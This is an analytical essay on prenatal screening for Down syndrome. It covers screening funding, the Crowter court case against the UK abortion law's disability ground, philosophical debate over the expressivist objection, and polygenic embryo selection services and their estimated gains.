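Money affects who gets a diagnosis of Down syndrome. Wilmot and colleagues reviewed policies in Europe, the United States, Australia and New Zealand and found that by 2021 at least 77% of countries paid the full cost of diagnostic tests. The share that fully funded abortion after a diagnosis rose from 52% in 1990 to 74% in 2021. Many American women still face costs. The review catalogues policies but does not show whether the changes in funding affected births.

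The way clinics present the test may matter as much. Dutch politicians worried about social pressure and "collective eugenics", according to *Implementing non-invasive prenatal testing for aneuploidy in a national healthcare system*. Before 2004, Dutch doctors could not raise screening without a medical reason. From 2007, staff first asked each woman whether she wanted to hear about it, because Dutch law recognises a "right not to know". Women paid about €160 for the test, and only about 27% took it, compared with around 90% in Denmark, where it was free and clinics presented it favourably.

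Because these differences occurred together, nobody can say how much of the gap is due to the fee, the conversation or women's existing convictions. In one Dutch survey, most women who declined screening had a fairly positive view of Down syndrome and a negative view of abortion. The Dutch reduction rate was higher than an uptake of 27% would suggest, partly because women of 36 and over, who have a large share of affected pregnancies, could go straight to a diagnostic test.

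The effect of the newer blood test, NIPT, on births is still unclear. Canada's reduction rate stayed just above 40% from 2007 to 2015 and then jumped to 53%. Some provinces began funding NIPT for women at increased risk in 2014, and de Graaf and colleagues think the two may be connected. In the Netherlands, the reduction rate was already rising and did not rise faster when NIPT became available to women at higher risk in 2014 or to all pregnant women in 2017. Scotland introduced the test in September 2020, too late for the study of births to 2021 to measure its effect.

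NIPT has clearly changed the path to a diagnosis. *The implementation and impact of non-invasive prenatal testing (NIPT) for Down's syndrome* (Sebire, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2024) pooled five studies of women with a higher-chance result from the older screening test. The share who went on to a diagnostic test fell from 75% before NIPT was introduced to 43% afterwards. NIPT could either raise or lower the number of babies born with Down's syndrome. A woman who would have refused an invasive diagnostic test may accept a blood test and then get a diagnosis she would otherwise not have had, while another may take the blood test for information and go no further. The review found too few figures from before NIPT to tell which effect is larger.

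### Whether standing fell along with births

According to the loss-of-support argument, people with Down syndrome will fare worse as their numbers fall, and Bryant describes two ways this could happen. First, people who know someone with a disability tend to have more positive attitudes to disability, and people with more positive attitudes tend to look less favourably on ending an affected pregnancy. If fewer people know someone with Down syndrome, attitudes could harden and more parents might choose termination, creating reinforcing feedback. Second, parents have won services and challenged stereotypes by campaigning, and there will be fewer of these parents if fewer children are born with the condition.

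The philosophers Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler gave the best-known reply in *From Chance to Choice* (2000). They argued that whether support will shrink is an empirical question, and that a smaller group might even receive more help per person from the same budget. Their more fundamental argument was that disabled people have a real interest in not becoming fewer, but others also have a legitimate interest in avoiding disability for themselves or their children. If the first interest always took priority, it would count against preventing disability by any means, including vaccines and safer births. The legal scholar Rosamund Scott also weighs competing interests in *Prenatal Testing, Reproductive Autonomy, and Disability Interests* (2005), and gives the parents' interest more weight when the condition is serious.

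This reply is a strong argument against forbidding the tests, but it barely addresses the harm to a person who loses a service because too few others need it. A government could accept everything the four philosophers say about parents and still owe that person something.

Historically, people with Down syndrome don't appear to have lost legal or social standing. In 1975 the US Congress gave disabled children a right to free public schooling, and in 1990 it banned discrimination against disabled people in employment and public services. The United Nations adopted a convention on their rights in 2006. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health began a Down syndrome research programme called INCLUDE, as Congress had instructed. Britain's parliament passed a Down Syndrome Act in 2022, which requires ministers to tell English public bodies how to meet the needs of people with Down syndrome.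 The Canadian Down Syndrome Society recalls that when it began in 1987, institutions were closing and people with Down syndrome were starting to live in their communities. Some now marry, hold jobs and live independently.

But most of this is a poor test of the argument, because the number of living people with Down syndrome was growing. In the United States it rose from 49,923 in 1950 to 206,366 in 2010, according to Neuroscience News' *Study Estimates Numbers of People With Down Syndrome in the US* (2016). Someone who believes that a group's standing depends on its numbers would have expected rights to expand in those decades. The prediction is about what happens when the number of living people falls, and in the countries where it is falling, the decline is recent.

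Most of these laws also cover disabled people in general. Australia began introducing a national disability insurance scheme in 2013, and people with Down syndrome benefit from it as part of a much larger group. If their standing depends on that larger group, a drop in their own numbers may do them little harm. Support that only they need, such as doctors who know how the condition develops in old age, would be more at risk.

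Longer life is the best-documented improvement, and *Birth incidence, deaths and hospitalisations of children and young people*, a study of Scottish children, attributes it partly to changed attitudes to disability. This is plausible, since surgery can only help a child whom a hospital considers worth operating on. The Canadian life expectancy figures cannot confirm it, because De Graaf and colleagues derived them from infant mortality in the whole population. They would show a large improvement just because medicine got better for everyone.

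Bryant notes that surveys in England found public attitudes to people with Down syndrome became more positive while uptake of screening rose. The termination rate stayed at around 90% in most of the UK. This counts against a simple version of the feedback, in which screening worsens attitudes and worse attitudes lead to more terminations. It also gives reason to doubt that friendlier attitudes will reduce terminations. Bryant suggests that the wish for reassurance about the fetus's health may influence the decision to have screening more than attitudes to Down syndrome do.

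The link between contact and attitudes is a correlation, and people who already feel warmly towards disabled people may seek out their company. Contact also affects people differently. In Bryant's survey of women who had a brother or sister with Down syndrome, positive feelings about the sibling were very evident, but a third saw the effect on themselves and their family less positively, and those women tended to favour testing and termination. The amount of contact also depends on where disabled people spend their time, as well as how many there are. A few hundred who work in shops and attend ordinary schools will meet more of the public than several thousand in institutions.

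Fewer births could also change which families campaign. Sebire, Wood and colleagues found that pregnancies with Down syndrome were almost twice as common in Scotland's least deprived areas as in its most deprived, because mothers in the least deprived areas were older. Live births with Down syndrome were about equally common in both. After adjusting for the mother's age and health board, the researchers found that babies with Down syndrome were 27% less common in the least deprived areas. Without selective termination, better-off families would have a disproportionate share of these children. Bryant imagines such a world, in which many of the additional children grow up in families with the resources to bring about social change. We can only guess whether those families would have won more for everyone with the condition.

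Massachusetts is a small counterexample to the idea that fewer people means weaker support. It had the largest shortfall in people with Down syndrome of the nine American states in the 2010 estimates, at 30%, compared with 11% in Kentucky. Yet Skotko singles out Massachusetts for its "outstanding network of parents" who talk to expectant couples and have trained similar groups in Brazil and Japan. Skotko works in the state and so is not a neutral judge. Massachusetts is also rich, which could explain both the high uptake of testing and the good network.

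Bryant does not think the position of people with Down syndrome is secure. Many families report a struggle "against the system" for the schooling, services and jobs they are entitled to, and the Covid-19 pandemic showed how precarious the rights of people with learning disabilities remain. These failures do not show that screening caused support to decline, because families fought for the same things before screening existed.

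None of this evidence isolates how the number of people with Down syndrome affects the support they receive. A proper test would follow regions where that number fell at different speeds and compare what happened to school places, specialist clinics and spending per person, after allowing for income and broader changes in disability policy. Australia, New Zealand and parts of Europe now have the falling numbers this test would need.

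The support that people with Down syndrome need will keep changing. They have a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease, and many will outlive the parents who campaigned for them. Because more of them reach their fifties and sixties, the Canadian Down Syndrome Society has asked for lifelong support. If a shrinking group loses allies, its oldest members may notice first, because their care depends more on what governments are willing to fund than on how many parents of young children are still campaigning.

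## The Crowter case and the objection that screening insults disabled people

In 2020 Heidi Crowter, an Englishwoman with Down syndrome, went to court over a British rule that allows abortion at any stage of pregnancy if the child is likely to be seriously disabled. Most other abortions must take place within 24 weeks. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes a tweet about the day her mother told her of the law: "I felt like a knife had been put into my heart."

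Her complaint is a version of the expressivist objection, which holds that selecting against a disability wrongs people who live with it by expressing a negative judgement about them. It would still apply even if every service improved, unlike the fear that people with Down syndrome will lose support as their numbers fall.

### What the claimants asked for

Under the Abortion Act 1967, an abortion is lawful if two doctors believe in good faith that it meets one of the Act's grounds. The ground at issue, section 1(1)(d), is a "substantial risk" that the child would be "seriously handicapped". In 1990 Parliament lowered the general time limit from 28 weeks to 24 and removed the limit for this ground. The High Court's *R (Crowter and Ors) v SSHSC* (2021) gives this history and explains that neither "substantial risk" nor "seriously handicapped" has a legal definition. The doctors' professional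 body advises its members to consider, among other things, possible treatments, likely suffering and the chance of an independent adult life. It thought a definitive list of medical conditions was unrealistic because doctors often cannot predict how severe a condition will be.

The lack of a definition gives doctors wide discretion. After an abortion for a cleft palate, a curate asked the courts to review the failure to prosecute the doctors. The police reinvestigated, but the prosecutor brought no charges because the two doctors had formed their opinion in good faith.

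When the High Court ruled, Crowter was 25 and recently married, with a job and her own flat. Another claimant, Maire Lea-Wilson, had learned at 35 weeks of pregnancy that her son Aidan very probably had Down syndrome. *Human rights and foetal impairment grounds for abortion* (Tongue, 2023) reports that she had declined screening earlier because she and her husband would have continued the pregnancy anyway. In her witness statement she described pressure, a lack of support and being made to feel guilty for not having had the tests. She felt this conveyed that a life with Down syndrome had no value. Aidan, the third claimant, was two at the time of the judgment and had met all his developmental milestones.

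The three claimants asked for a declaration that the rule was incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Such a declaration does not strike down a law, but in practice Parliament would have had to reconsider this one.

A win for the claimants would probably have had little effect on the number of babies born with Down syndrome. In 2019 doctors carried out 275 abortions after 24 weeks. The forms for 19 of them listed Down syndrome, and six of those also listed other conditions. In 2018 there were 799 terminations for Down syndrome at all stages of pregnancy, and 722 babies were born alive with the condition. The claimants objected to the whole disability ground, but without it doctors could still approve an abortion before 24 weeks because of a risk to the woman's physical or mental health.

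### How the courts treated a perceived message

The High Court dismissed the claim in September 2021. The claims on behalf of fetuses failed because the European Court of Human Rights has never held that a fetus has rights under the Convention. The remaining claims concerned the rights of disabled people already born. Lord Shinkwin, a severely disabled member of the House of Lords, told the court that the rule stigmatises disabled people before they are born. An academic witness, Professor Scior, presented research suggesting that stigma in legislation can promote prejudice. The judges were not persuaded of "any causal connection" between the rule and the discrimination that people with Down syndrome still face. They added that Parliament had given women a choice without imposing one. They also said that what had happened to Lea-Wilson was contrary to official guidance and that one person's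 experience could not make a statute unlawful.

The claimants also argued that the rule discriminated against disabled people. Courts normally demand "very weighty reasons" for treating people differently because of disability. *High Court* (2021), a UK Human Rights Blog commentary on the ruling, criticises the judges for not properly explaining why they applied a looser standard.

The Court of Appeal heard only the part of the case about living people, and dismissed it unanimously in November 2022. The official summary of its judgment, *Crowter and Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2022), presents the argument more sympathetically than the High Court had. The judges recognised that the law will upset many disabled people and that some will take it to mean their lives are worth less, but they held that this perception did not by itself interfere with anyone's rights.

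Lord Justice Underhill, who gave the main judgment, accepted that serious negative stereotyping can violate the right to a private life by damaging a group's sense of identity and self-worth. The principle came from a case in which a Roma man complained that an academic book and two dictionaries insulted Roma people. The European Court later applied it in favour of a survivor of the Mauthausen concentration camp, after an Austrian journal described the camp's freed prisoners as criminals. Underhill thought Crowter's case was different because those publications were about the groups themselves, while the abortion rule is about the unborn. He found it understandable that disabled people saw a message in the rule. But other people, he wrote, "draw a clear line at the moment of birth" and deny that the rule implies anything about those already living.

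His test was whether anything in the law's terms or effect "unequivocally conveys that message" by an objective standard. He thought a looser test would have very undesirable consequences, according to the law report from ICLR, a publisher of court decisions. Many people belong to groups that matter to their identity, and many ordinary statements and policies strike some members of those groups as demeaning. If that were enough to infringe their rights, governments and citizens would find it hard to debate or decide anything sensitive. The court also held that, even if the rule had interfered with the claimants' rights, Parliament had wide discretion over how to balance those rights against the rights of pregnant women.

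Foster, in *Abortion in Wonderland*, calls this reasoning "palpable nonsense". He imagines a law that allows abortion up to birth for a fetus with red hair, and a man who assures a red-haired woman that the law has nothing to do with people already born. Hardly anyone would believe him. But red hair does not make a child ill or hard to care for, so it is hard to think of a reason for such a law except dislike of red hair. Supporters of the disability rule can point to the demands of care or to a child's suffering, so the meaning of that rule is open to dispute.

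When a reader objected that parents are mostly thinking about their own future, Foster replied that ending a life for the sake of someone's wishes means valuing the life less than those wishes. If true, this applies to any abortion, so it cannot show a special insult to disabled people.

Tongue thinks the judges were right about the law but that the rule still does "recognitive harm", which is damage to a group's dignity that can occur even if the group is treated equally in every other way. Underhill had distinguished between a law that reflects old prejudices and one that causes them. Tongue thinks reflecting them is enough to do this harm. She proposes repealing the disability ground and widening the other grounds for abortion after 24 weeks, so that women would keep their access and the statute would no longer single out disability. A United Nations committee on disability rights made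 a similar recommendation to Britain in 2017. People can therefore accept Crowter's complaint about the law's message without wanting fewer abortions, and Foster's suggestion of a 24-week limit for everyone is only one way to address it.

The UK Supreme Court refused to hear the case (Catholic News Agency, *Woman with Down syndrome sues over abortion law*). In May 2023, Crowter's lawyers announced that they would go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (Bliecke, 2023). Crowter posted the application herself in late August, writing that "it's wrong to screen out people like us" (Laver, 2023, *Crowter Euro campaign*). More than three years later, no decision appears to have been published. The court may already have rejected the application, since it turns away many without publishing a judgment.

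The rule remains in force. By April 2026 the House of Lords had voted to end criminal penalties for women in England and Wales who have an abortion outside the law, but the legal limits on when doctors may provide one still apply (Atkinson, 2026, *'No limits' abortion claim misleads*).

### The objection as an argument

The courts had to decide whether the law violated a legal right. Philosophers have argued since the early 1990s about whether selecting against disability is a moral wrong, and their version of the argument covers testing as well as abortion law. It has two premises and a conclusion:

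1. Using tests to select against a disability, or offering tests for that purpose, expresses a negative judgement about people who have it.
2. Expressing that judgement wrongs those people.
3. Selecting against a disability, or offering the means to do so, therefore wrongs people who live with it.

The best-known statement of this objection is in *The Rejected Body* (1996), by the philosopher Susan Wendell. She wrote that the widespread use of selective abortion sends disabled people the message "we do not want any more like you" (quoted in Burke, 2021, *Hostile environments?*).

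The bioethicist Adrienne Asch argued that a choice about a fetus could involve a judgement about people. In her view, parents who wanted a child but end the pregnancy after learning one fact about it are letting a single trait outweigh everything else the child might have been. Disabled people are familiar with this treatment from people who see only their diagnosis. Asch compared it to a professor dismissing a student because of her appearance.

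In a 2000 essay, Erik Parens and Asch argued that anyone who thinks for a moment about how societies have treated disabled people can appreciate why many see prenatal testing as dangerous.

Asch wanted professionals to talk differently about disability and to give prospective parents fuller information about it, but she did not want to limit parents' options. Burke, who has a disabled child, also supports a woman's right to choose, but she believes a diagnosis of Down syndrome alone is not a sufficient reason to end an otherwise wanted pregnancy. She admits the two views are hard to combine in practice.

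### Whether the choice expresses a judgement

Allen Buchanan, an early critic of the objection, proposed that a decision expresses a judgement only if a person must hold that judgement to be motivated to make the decision, or to make it rationally. Ending a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome meets neither condition. A couple could end the pregnancy because they are exhausted, poor or already caring for a sick relative, and still regard people with Down syndrome as their equals.

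Jamie Lindemann Nelson, another philosopher, reached a similar conclusion by considering how symbols get their meaning. Burning a flag conveys contempt because people share a convention about what it means, but they have no such convention for a prenatal test.

Søren Holm answers that people do not fully control what their actions express. An artist may burn a flag to comment on the decline of nationalism, but onlookers can reasonably infer contempt for the country. In *Disability, Relational Equality, and the Expressivist Objection*, Magnusson (2025) applies this point to selective abortion. He argues that, given the long history of stigma, disabled people may legitimately interpret the decision as a negative judgement, whatever the couple intended.

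I think Holm is right that intention doesn't determine whether an act is insulting, but his argument depends on someone seeing the act. A flag-burner wants an audience, but most couples who end a pregnancy tell few people, and a person with Down syndrome will rarely know about any particular decision.

In a related reply, the philosopher Bonnie Steinbock argues that a couple can wish to avoid having a disabled child without valuing disabled people less. The couple may fear for their marriage, want to spare the child hardship, or hope for a child they can relate to more easily. Magnusson describes a couple who expect a disabled child to bring them joy but want to protect their social life. Their motive is hardly admirable, but it does not seem to be a judgement about disabled people.

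Magnusson responds that listing possible motives does not show how common each one is. He imagines missing his uncle's birthday party. He might have had to work or written down the wrong date, but these innocent explanations are irrelevant if he stayed away because he cannot stand his uncle. Even parents with kind motives can be mistaken about disability. They may want to spare a child a miserable life but have an outdated idea of what that life would be like.

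This makes the dispute partly empirical, and neither side has done much to settle it. The Danish interviews and surveys contain little evidence about how parents who end a pregnancy regard people with Down syndrome. Parents can also be wrong about life with Down syndrome without feeling contempt for people who have it. Better information, which is roughly what Asch wanted, would correct that mistake.

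### Whether preventing a condition insults those who have it

Doctors advise women to take folic acid before and in early pregnancy because it lowers the chance of spina bifida, a defect of the spine. Few people, if any, think this advice insults people with spina bifida. Magnusson discusses the same argument applied to cancer, which is that nobody regards cancer research as an attack on cancer patients, and that we want less of the disease because we care about the people who get it. Buchanan argues that we can consistently want fewer disabilities and value everyone who has one as an equal.

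Disability advocates answer that folic acid and chemotherapy help someone who exists or will exist, while selection determines who will exist. A woman who takes folic acid may have the same child without spina bifida. Down syndrome is present from the start, and no treatment removes the extra chromosome, so after a diagnosis parents can avoid the condition only by not having that child.

This difference is real, but it does not by itself make the choice insulting. If a woman waits three months before trying to conceive because she is taking a drug that can cause birth defects, she will have a different child than she would otherwise have had, and nobody would accuse her of insulting disabled people. Screening seems different because the parents already know of a particular fetus and reject it for one trait. This is Asch's objection, and the comparison with folic acid does not help to answer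 it.

Buchanan's reply also assumes that a disability makes a life worse. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes distinguishes being worse off in one respect from being worse off overall, since a disability may prevent some good things and make others possible. Magnusson accepts this for many conditions but not for Tay-Sachs disease, because children with it suffer greatly and die young.

Some people, including many Deaf people, also regard their disability as part of who they are, and they find it difficult to separate a low opinion of the condition from a low opinion of themselves. Buchanan and his co-authors doubted that this extends to Down syndrome, because there is no Down syndrome culture comparable to Deaf culture. But Crowter's phrase "people like us" suggests that a person can identify with others who have the condition without sharing a separate language or culture.

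### Whether being hurt means being wronged

Even if disabled people are right to see a negative judgement in screening, it doesn't follow that anyone has wronged them. People often express low opinions of others, and many of these opinions hurt without violating anything the other person is owed.

Timothy Murphy, a bioethicist, argues that parents who select against disability do no harm that could justify restricting their choices. He says disabled people can still form relationships, study, travel, practise a religion and benefit from social support, so the "fundamental goods" in their lives "remain intact". Nelson argues that it would be odd to tell people their pain is not real because they have misinterpreted a practice, since pain is an experience and not an interpretation.

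If Nelson is right, neither side will make much progress by arguing about what a prenatal test expresses. The Court of Appeal came close to this position when it accepted that Crowter's hurt was genuine but held that the hurt did not establish a breach of her rights.

Magnusson thinks Murphy is too quick to conclude that no one is wronged because no one is materially harmed. To explain how a judgement could wrong people, he draws on relational equality, the view that justice requires citizens to have the same basic status as well as a fair share of goods. On this view, a state must treat all citizens with equal concern and respect, and must be seen to do so. Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes, whose work on law he follows, use racially segregated washrooms as an example. Even if the washrooms were equally good and the legislators were only pandering to voters, the law would treat one group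 as a source of pollution. It would wrong that group because of what it expresses, given its history and the reasons anyone could offer for it.

He then imagines a government that offers a test for achondroplasia, the most common cause of dwarfism, as part of basic pregnancy care. Dwarfism carries some medical risks, but he argues that many of its disadvantages come from stigma and from buildings and habits designed for taller people. Many people with dwarfism are proud of their community. The government therefore cannot plausibly say that it is protecting children from a bad life. Magnusson argues that the remaining reason is the idea that society would be better without people with dwarfism, which gives them a legitimate complaint. He adds that official signals of inferiority probably damage self-respect, which makes it harder to take up other opportunities.

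He accepts that this argument has limits. The complaint is mainly against institutions, not parents. It also has to be weighed against parents' interest in having a close relationship with their child over many years, which may outweigh the complaint for Tay-Sachs. He thinks the state should stop supporting a test when most of the disadvantage is social, and spend the money on removing that disadvantage. The state may offer the test when the disadvantage is severe and would exist in any society. He places intellectual disabilities between these extremes, does not say what should happen with Down syndrome, and expects deep disagreement about where to draw the line.

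Down syndrome is hard to place on this scale. Better schools and friendlier employers would remove some of its disadvantages, but not the heart defects or the high risk of Alzheimer's disease.

Drawing the line could also make the insult worse. A health service that followed Magnusson's advice would drop the tests for conditions it judged compatible with a good life and keep the rest. At present, a person with Down syndrome can tell herself that the NHS tests for the condition because it is common and easy to detect. If officials kept the test after reviewing which lives go well, she would know they had judged her condition incompatible with a good life. The claimants criticised the Abortion Act as vague because it does not list conditions, but leaving out a list at least avoids telling people this.

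Magnusson's dwarfism example is also easier than most real cases. He assumes that parents who would rather not have a child with dwarfism act on little more than prejudice, but some may be worried about surgery or sleep apnoea. He also concedes that a programme would be less suspect if its purpose were to help parents prepare, which is one reason women give for having tests.

### What families and disabled people say

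In a survey published in 2011 by Brian Skotko and two colleagues, nearly 99% of 284 Americans with Down syndrome aged 12 and over said they were happy with their lives, and 97% said they liked who they were. The researchers found them through Down syndrome organisations, which probably attract families who are doing relatively well, and people with severe disabilities are less able to fill in a questionnaire. The survey helps assess whether parents' fears are accurate, but it did not ask about screening and so doesn't show whether the test is an insult.

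In a statement published by the campaign group Right To Life UK, Crowter said "I have a great life" and that the law tells people like her they are "less valuable than others". But she and Shinkwin are campaigners, and their evidence shows that some disabled people feel demeaned, not how many do. A plain-language survey asking people with Down syndrome who aren't campaigners how they feel about screening would be much more useful here than more argument about flags.

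Families have complaints in both directions. In England, some women told professional bodies that staff had challenged their decisions. The colleges of obstetricians and midwives and the Society of Radiographers responded in December 2020 with a joint statement telling staff to respect whatever a woman decides and to present information without steering her.

In Northern Ireland, the complaint is that the health service offers too little screening. Northern Ireland is the only part of the UK that does not routinely offer publicly funded screening for Down syndrome and the two rarer conditions in the first three months of pregnancy. Most women there learn about these conditions only after a scan at around 18 to 20 weeks, or after the birth. In *The absence of first-trimester antenatal screening in Northern Ireland*, Bloomer, Heaney and Lougarre (2026) describe a meeting they held in January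 2024 with families who had ended a pregnancy after a diagnosis of a fatal or serious condition. The families wanted early screening as an option. Women described having to decide in a hurry, going through a more traumatic procedure late in pregnancy, and losing their privacy because they were already visibly pregnant.

In autumn 2025 the same researchers held three meetings with families who had had a baby with one of the conditions, and a fourth with professionals and support organisations. They conclude that the lack of early screening is likely to lead to human rights violations. Crowter's lawyers also used human rights law against the state, but they objected to it allowing selection, while these researchers object to it providing information too late. Both groups are small and unrepresentative, but they show why "what families want" is a poor basis for a policy unless the policy specifies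 which families it means.

Lea-Wilson never wanted to end the pregnancy, but she still came away believing that the people around her thought her son's life had no value. Her account was mostly about how people had treated her, and less about the test or the statute.

### Parents, programmes and patterns

The strength of the objection depends on whom Wendell's "we" refers to. It most obviously could mean a parent who makes a choice, or the officials who run a screening programme. But the phrase "widespread use" suggests a pattern of thousands of choices that nobody chose as a whole.

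The objection is weakest when applied to parents. Their reasons vary, their decisions are usually private, and most of them are not trying to tell disabled people anything. Lady Justice Thirlwall, one of the appeal judges in Crowter's case, emphasised that an abortion within the law is the woman's own decision. Some parents will insult people with the condition in the ordinary sense of the word, for example by announcing that nobody should have a child like that, but this would be an insult even if they had not had a test.

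The objection is much stronger against officials who run a screening programme, because they choose which conditions to test for and have to give reasons. Some of their reasons have been blunt, as in the Danish cost comparison of 1977. Burke cites a French public health expert who admitted that politicians could not openly say they wanted fewer children with chromosomal conditions in order to save money. Health economists still do this kind of calculation. One American group compared the cost of finding and ending affected pregnancies with the cost of a child's first five years with Down syndrome, and reported savings. If a health service defends its programme this way, a person with Down syndrome can feel insulted without any theory about what screening expresses.

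Health services, including Denmark's, now usually say that they offer screening to inform women's choices. This only partly answers the objection. Magnusson points out that the meaning of a state's action depends on its context as well as its stated purpose. Officials still have to explain why they pay to give parents this information about a fetus rather than information about many other traits. They can honestly answer that parents want it, but that answer shifts part of the responsibility back to the parents.

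Suppose parents got the information in some way that no government or company had designed, and nine in ten of those who learned of Down syndrome ended the pregnancy. Someone with the condition might feel just as unwanted as Crowter did. But on Buchanan's tests the pattern would express nothing, because only a person can have motives or beliefs. Holm's argument would fail too, since it is about what onlookers may infer from somebody's act. Anderson and Pildes are concerned with actions of the state, and the state does not act in this case.

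The termination rate would still be evidence of what parents want. A short man who learns that few women on a dating site reply to short men has learned something painful about their preferences, but none of these women has insulted him, and they did not jointly decide to avoid him. He would have a complaint against the site's owners if they had labelled short men as undesirable. Similarly, a termination rate of 90% is good evidence that most parents in that position do not want to raise a child with Down syndrome, but, as Schelling's warning about inferring motives from patterns suggests, it is poor evidence of what they think about people who have it.

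Someone could reply that social meanings often arise without anyone choosing them. A slur demeans people even though no one person decided it would be a slur. Similarly, people might come to take a very high termination rate to mean that Down syndrome is something to avoid, and children with the condition might grow up knowing this. Tongue's "recognitive harm" could describe their situation even if no statute mentioned disability.

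I think this plausibly explains how people could lose dignity. But a slur wrongs someone when a speaker uses it, and in the imagined case nobody is speaking. People are wronged only if somebody owed them something different and could have provided it. So the objection, as Wendell and Asch made it, fails when there is no speaker. The pattern may still be bad for people with Down syndrome, and they may have other complaints, including the loss of support, that do not depend on anyone expressing anything. Anyone who wanted to argue that employers insult people in general by choosing AI over them would face the same difficulty.

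Governments are usually involved in screening. They publish the termination rates, fund the tests and decide what happens to people born with the condition. Once they know about the pattern of terminations, their response can express respect or indifference. The philosopher Jonathan Glover thinks that people who favour selection should send a clear signal that they have no "ugly attitudes" about disability. From a government, reliable services would be a more convincing signal than a statement. A midwife or doctor who congratulates a woman in Lea-Wilson's position and offers her help can also change what she hears in the clinic, without changing the law or anyone else's choices.

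## Embryo selection and the dispute over liberal eugenics

Prenatal screening for Down syndrome gives parents information about one pregnancy. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory, may have several embryos to choose from before pregnancy begins. Clinics have long tested such embryos for single-gene diseases and for extra or missing chromosomes. Some companies now also rank them by their risk of common diseases such as diabetes, and a few rank them by predicted height or intelligence.

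Liberal eugenics is the view that parents may choose their children's genetic traits if the state stays neutral and does not coerce them. Critics doubt that these conditions are enough, because if most parents want the same traits or fear the same disadvantages, their separate choices might produce much the same population as a government plan.

### How a company ranks embryos

Common diseases, and traits such as height, depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, as well as on upbringing and luck. Researchers estimate each variant's effect by comparing the genomes of hundreds of thousands of people. A polygenic score adds up the variants someone carries, weighting each by its estimated effect. To score an embryo, a clinic removes a few cells from its outer layer, a laboratory reads their DNA, and software calculates the score. The couple can choose the embryo with the lowest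 predicted risk for transfer to the womb, or rule out those with a high risk and pick from the rest.

Embryos from one couple differ less than strangers do, because they draw on the same two parents' genes. *PEStimate* (Klausner, Revital and colleagues, 2026), a free calculator for the effects of embryo screening, uses the rule that if a score explains a share r² of the variation in a population, the variance of the score among siblings is half as large, r²/2. A company that tests its predictions on unrelated people will therefore overstate what a couple can gain. Klausner and colleagues found this fault in the calculator of one company, Genomic Prediction.

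Scores can also pick up family background. Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, notes that the score for years of education explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings, who grew up in the same home. Among people of colour it explains almost none.

A couple with ten embryos and scores for a dozen diseases also needs a way to combine the scores. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* (Munday and Savulescu, 2021) describes a "genomic index" that gives each embryo one number, weighting each disease by how common it is and how much healthy life it takes away. Whoever sets the weights decides how much heart disease counts relative to schizophrenia. The index may also leave out side effects of selection. Scores for schizophrenia correlate with creativity, and scores for intelligence with autism, so a couple selecting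 on one trait may unknowingly select on another.

### What the companies sell

Orchid, a Californian company, scores embryos only for health. It charges $2,500 per embryo, tests for more than 1,200 single-gene conditions and gives scores for illnesses such as bipolar disorder and Alzheimer's disease, according to The Washington Post's *Inside the Silicon Valley push to breed super-babies*. Herasight, in North Carolina, also predicts height, body mass index, longevity and IQ. Nucleus Genomics, in New York, adds eye colour, hair colour, baldness, acne and left-handedness. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, calls the service "genetic optimization" in NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026).

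The market is small but growing. By May 2026 the companies said they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens or possibly hundreds of babies had been born. Screening can cost as much as $50,000, on top of IVF. *ImputePGTA* describes how Herasight reconstructs each embryo's genome from the parents' sequenced genomes and the results of a routine chromosome test, which lets couples get the company's scores through their local clinic.

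The customers NPR interviewed mostly talked about disease. Christian Ward, a tax accountant with type 1 diabetes, wanted to spare a child from depending on insulin. Max Reilly had known people with Alzheimer's disease and mainly wanted to lower his children's risk of it, but he and his wife also hoped for the smartest children possible. These mixed motives seem typical of wider opinion. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) cites national surveys in which most Americans approved of selecting against complex diseases and about half accepted selecting for intelligence.

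### How much a couple can gain

In September 2026 Nucleus published estimates for intelligence, which Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* summarises. Among ten embryos, the company expects a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest and lowest predictions. The relevant figure for a couple is the top embryo's lead over an average one, about 7.2 points, because without the test they would have picked more or less at random.

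The sibling rule roughly reproduces this figure. Nucleus reports that its score explains about 19% of the variation in intelligence. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and the best of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is

15 × √(0.19 / 2) × 1.54 ≈ 7.1 points

With five embryos, the 1.54 falls to 1.16 and the gain to about 5.4 points.

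Both figures assume that the chosen embryo becomes a baby. Many embryos do not, even when their chromosomes are normal, and the couple must then try the next-ranked one. Klausner and colleagues show that earlier estimates of the benefit were too high because they ignored this. Their paper deals with disease, but the same reasoning applies to IQ. If each transferred embryo has a 40% chance of being born, a rate the paper uses in one example, the expected gain falls from 7.1 to about 4.5 points with ten embryos and from 5.4 to about 2.4 with five. Older women would gain even less because they often have fewer usable embryos.

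Independent estimates are similar. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulated 100,000 families and found a gain of about 6 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos, without accounting for failed transfers. For comparison, when the same person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the two scores differ by 8 points on average. The gain levels off quickly as the number of embryos grows. No one has yet checked these predictions against adult intelligence, because the children born after selection are too young.

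The benefit of selecting against a disease depends heavily on how common it is. Klausner and colleagues note that selection might halve the risk of schizophrenia under ideal conditions with many embryos. If 1% of people develop a disease, halving the risk lowers it to 0.5%, so 200 couples would have to select an embryo to prevent one case. A couple with a strong family history has more to gain. Munday and Savulescu describe a study that treated adult siblings from families with type 1 diabetes as if they were embryos. Choosing the sibling with the lowest score reduced the risk by 45% with two siblings and by 72% with five.

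### Rules in the United States and Britain

The United States has no law specifically about which embryos a couple may select. In 2024 the Food and Drug Administration issued a rule that would have regulated most tests designed and run by a single laboratory as medical devices. A court struck the rule down and the agency has since rescinded it, as Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026) explains. State regulators, the Federal Trade Commission and private litigants, among others, can still act.

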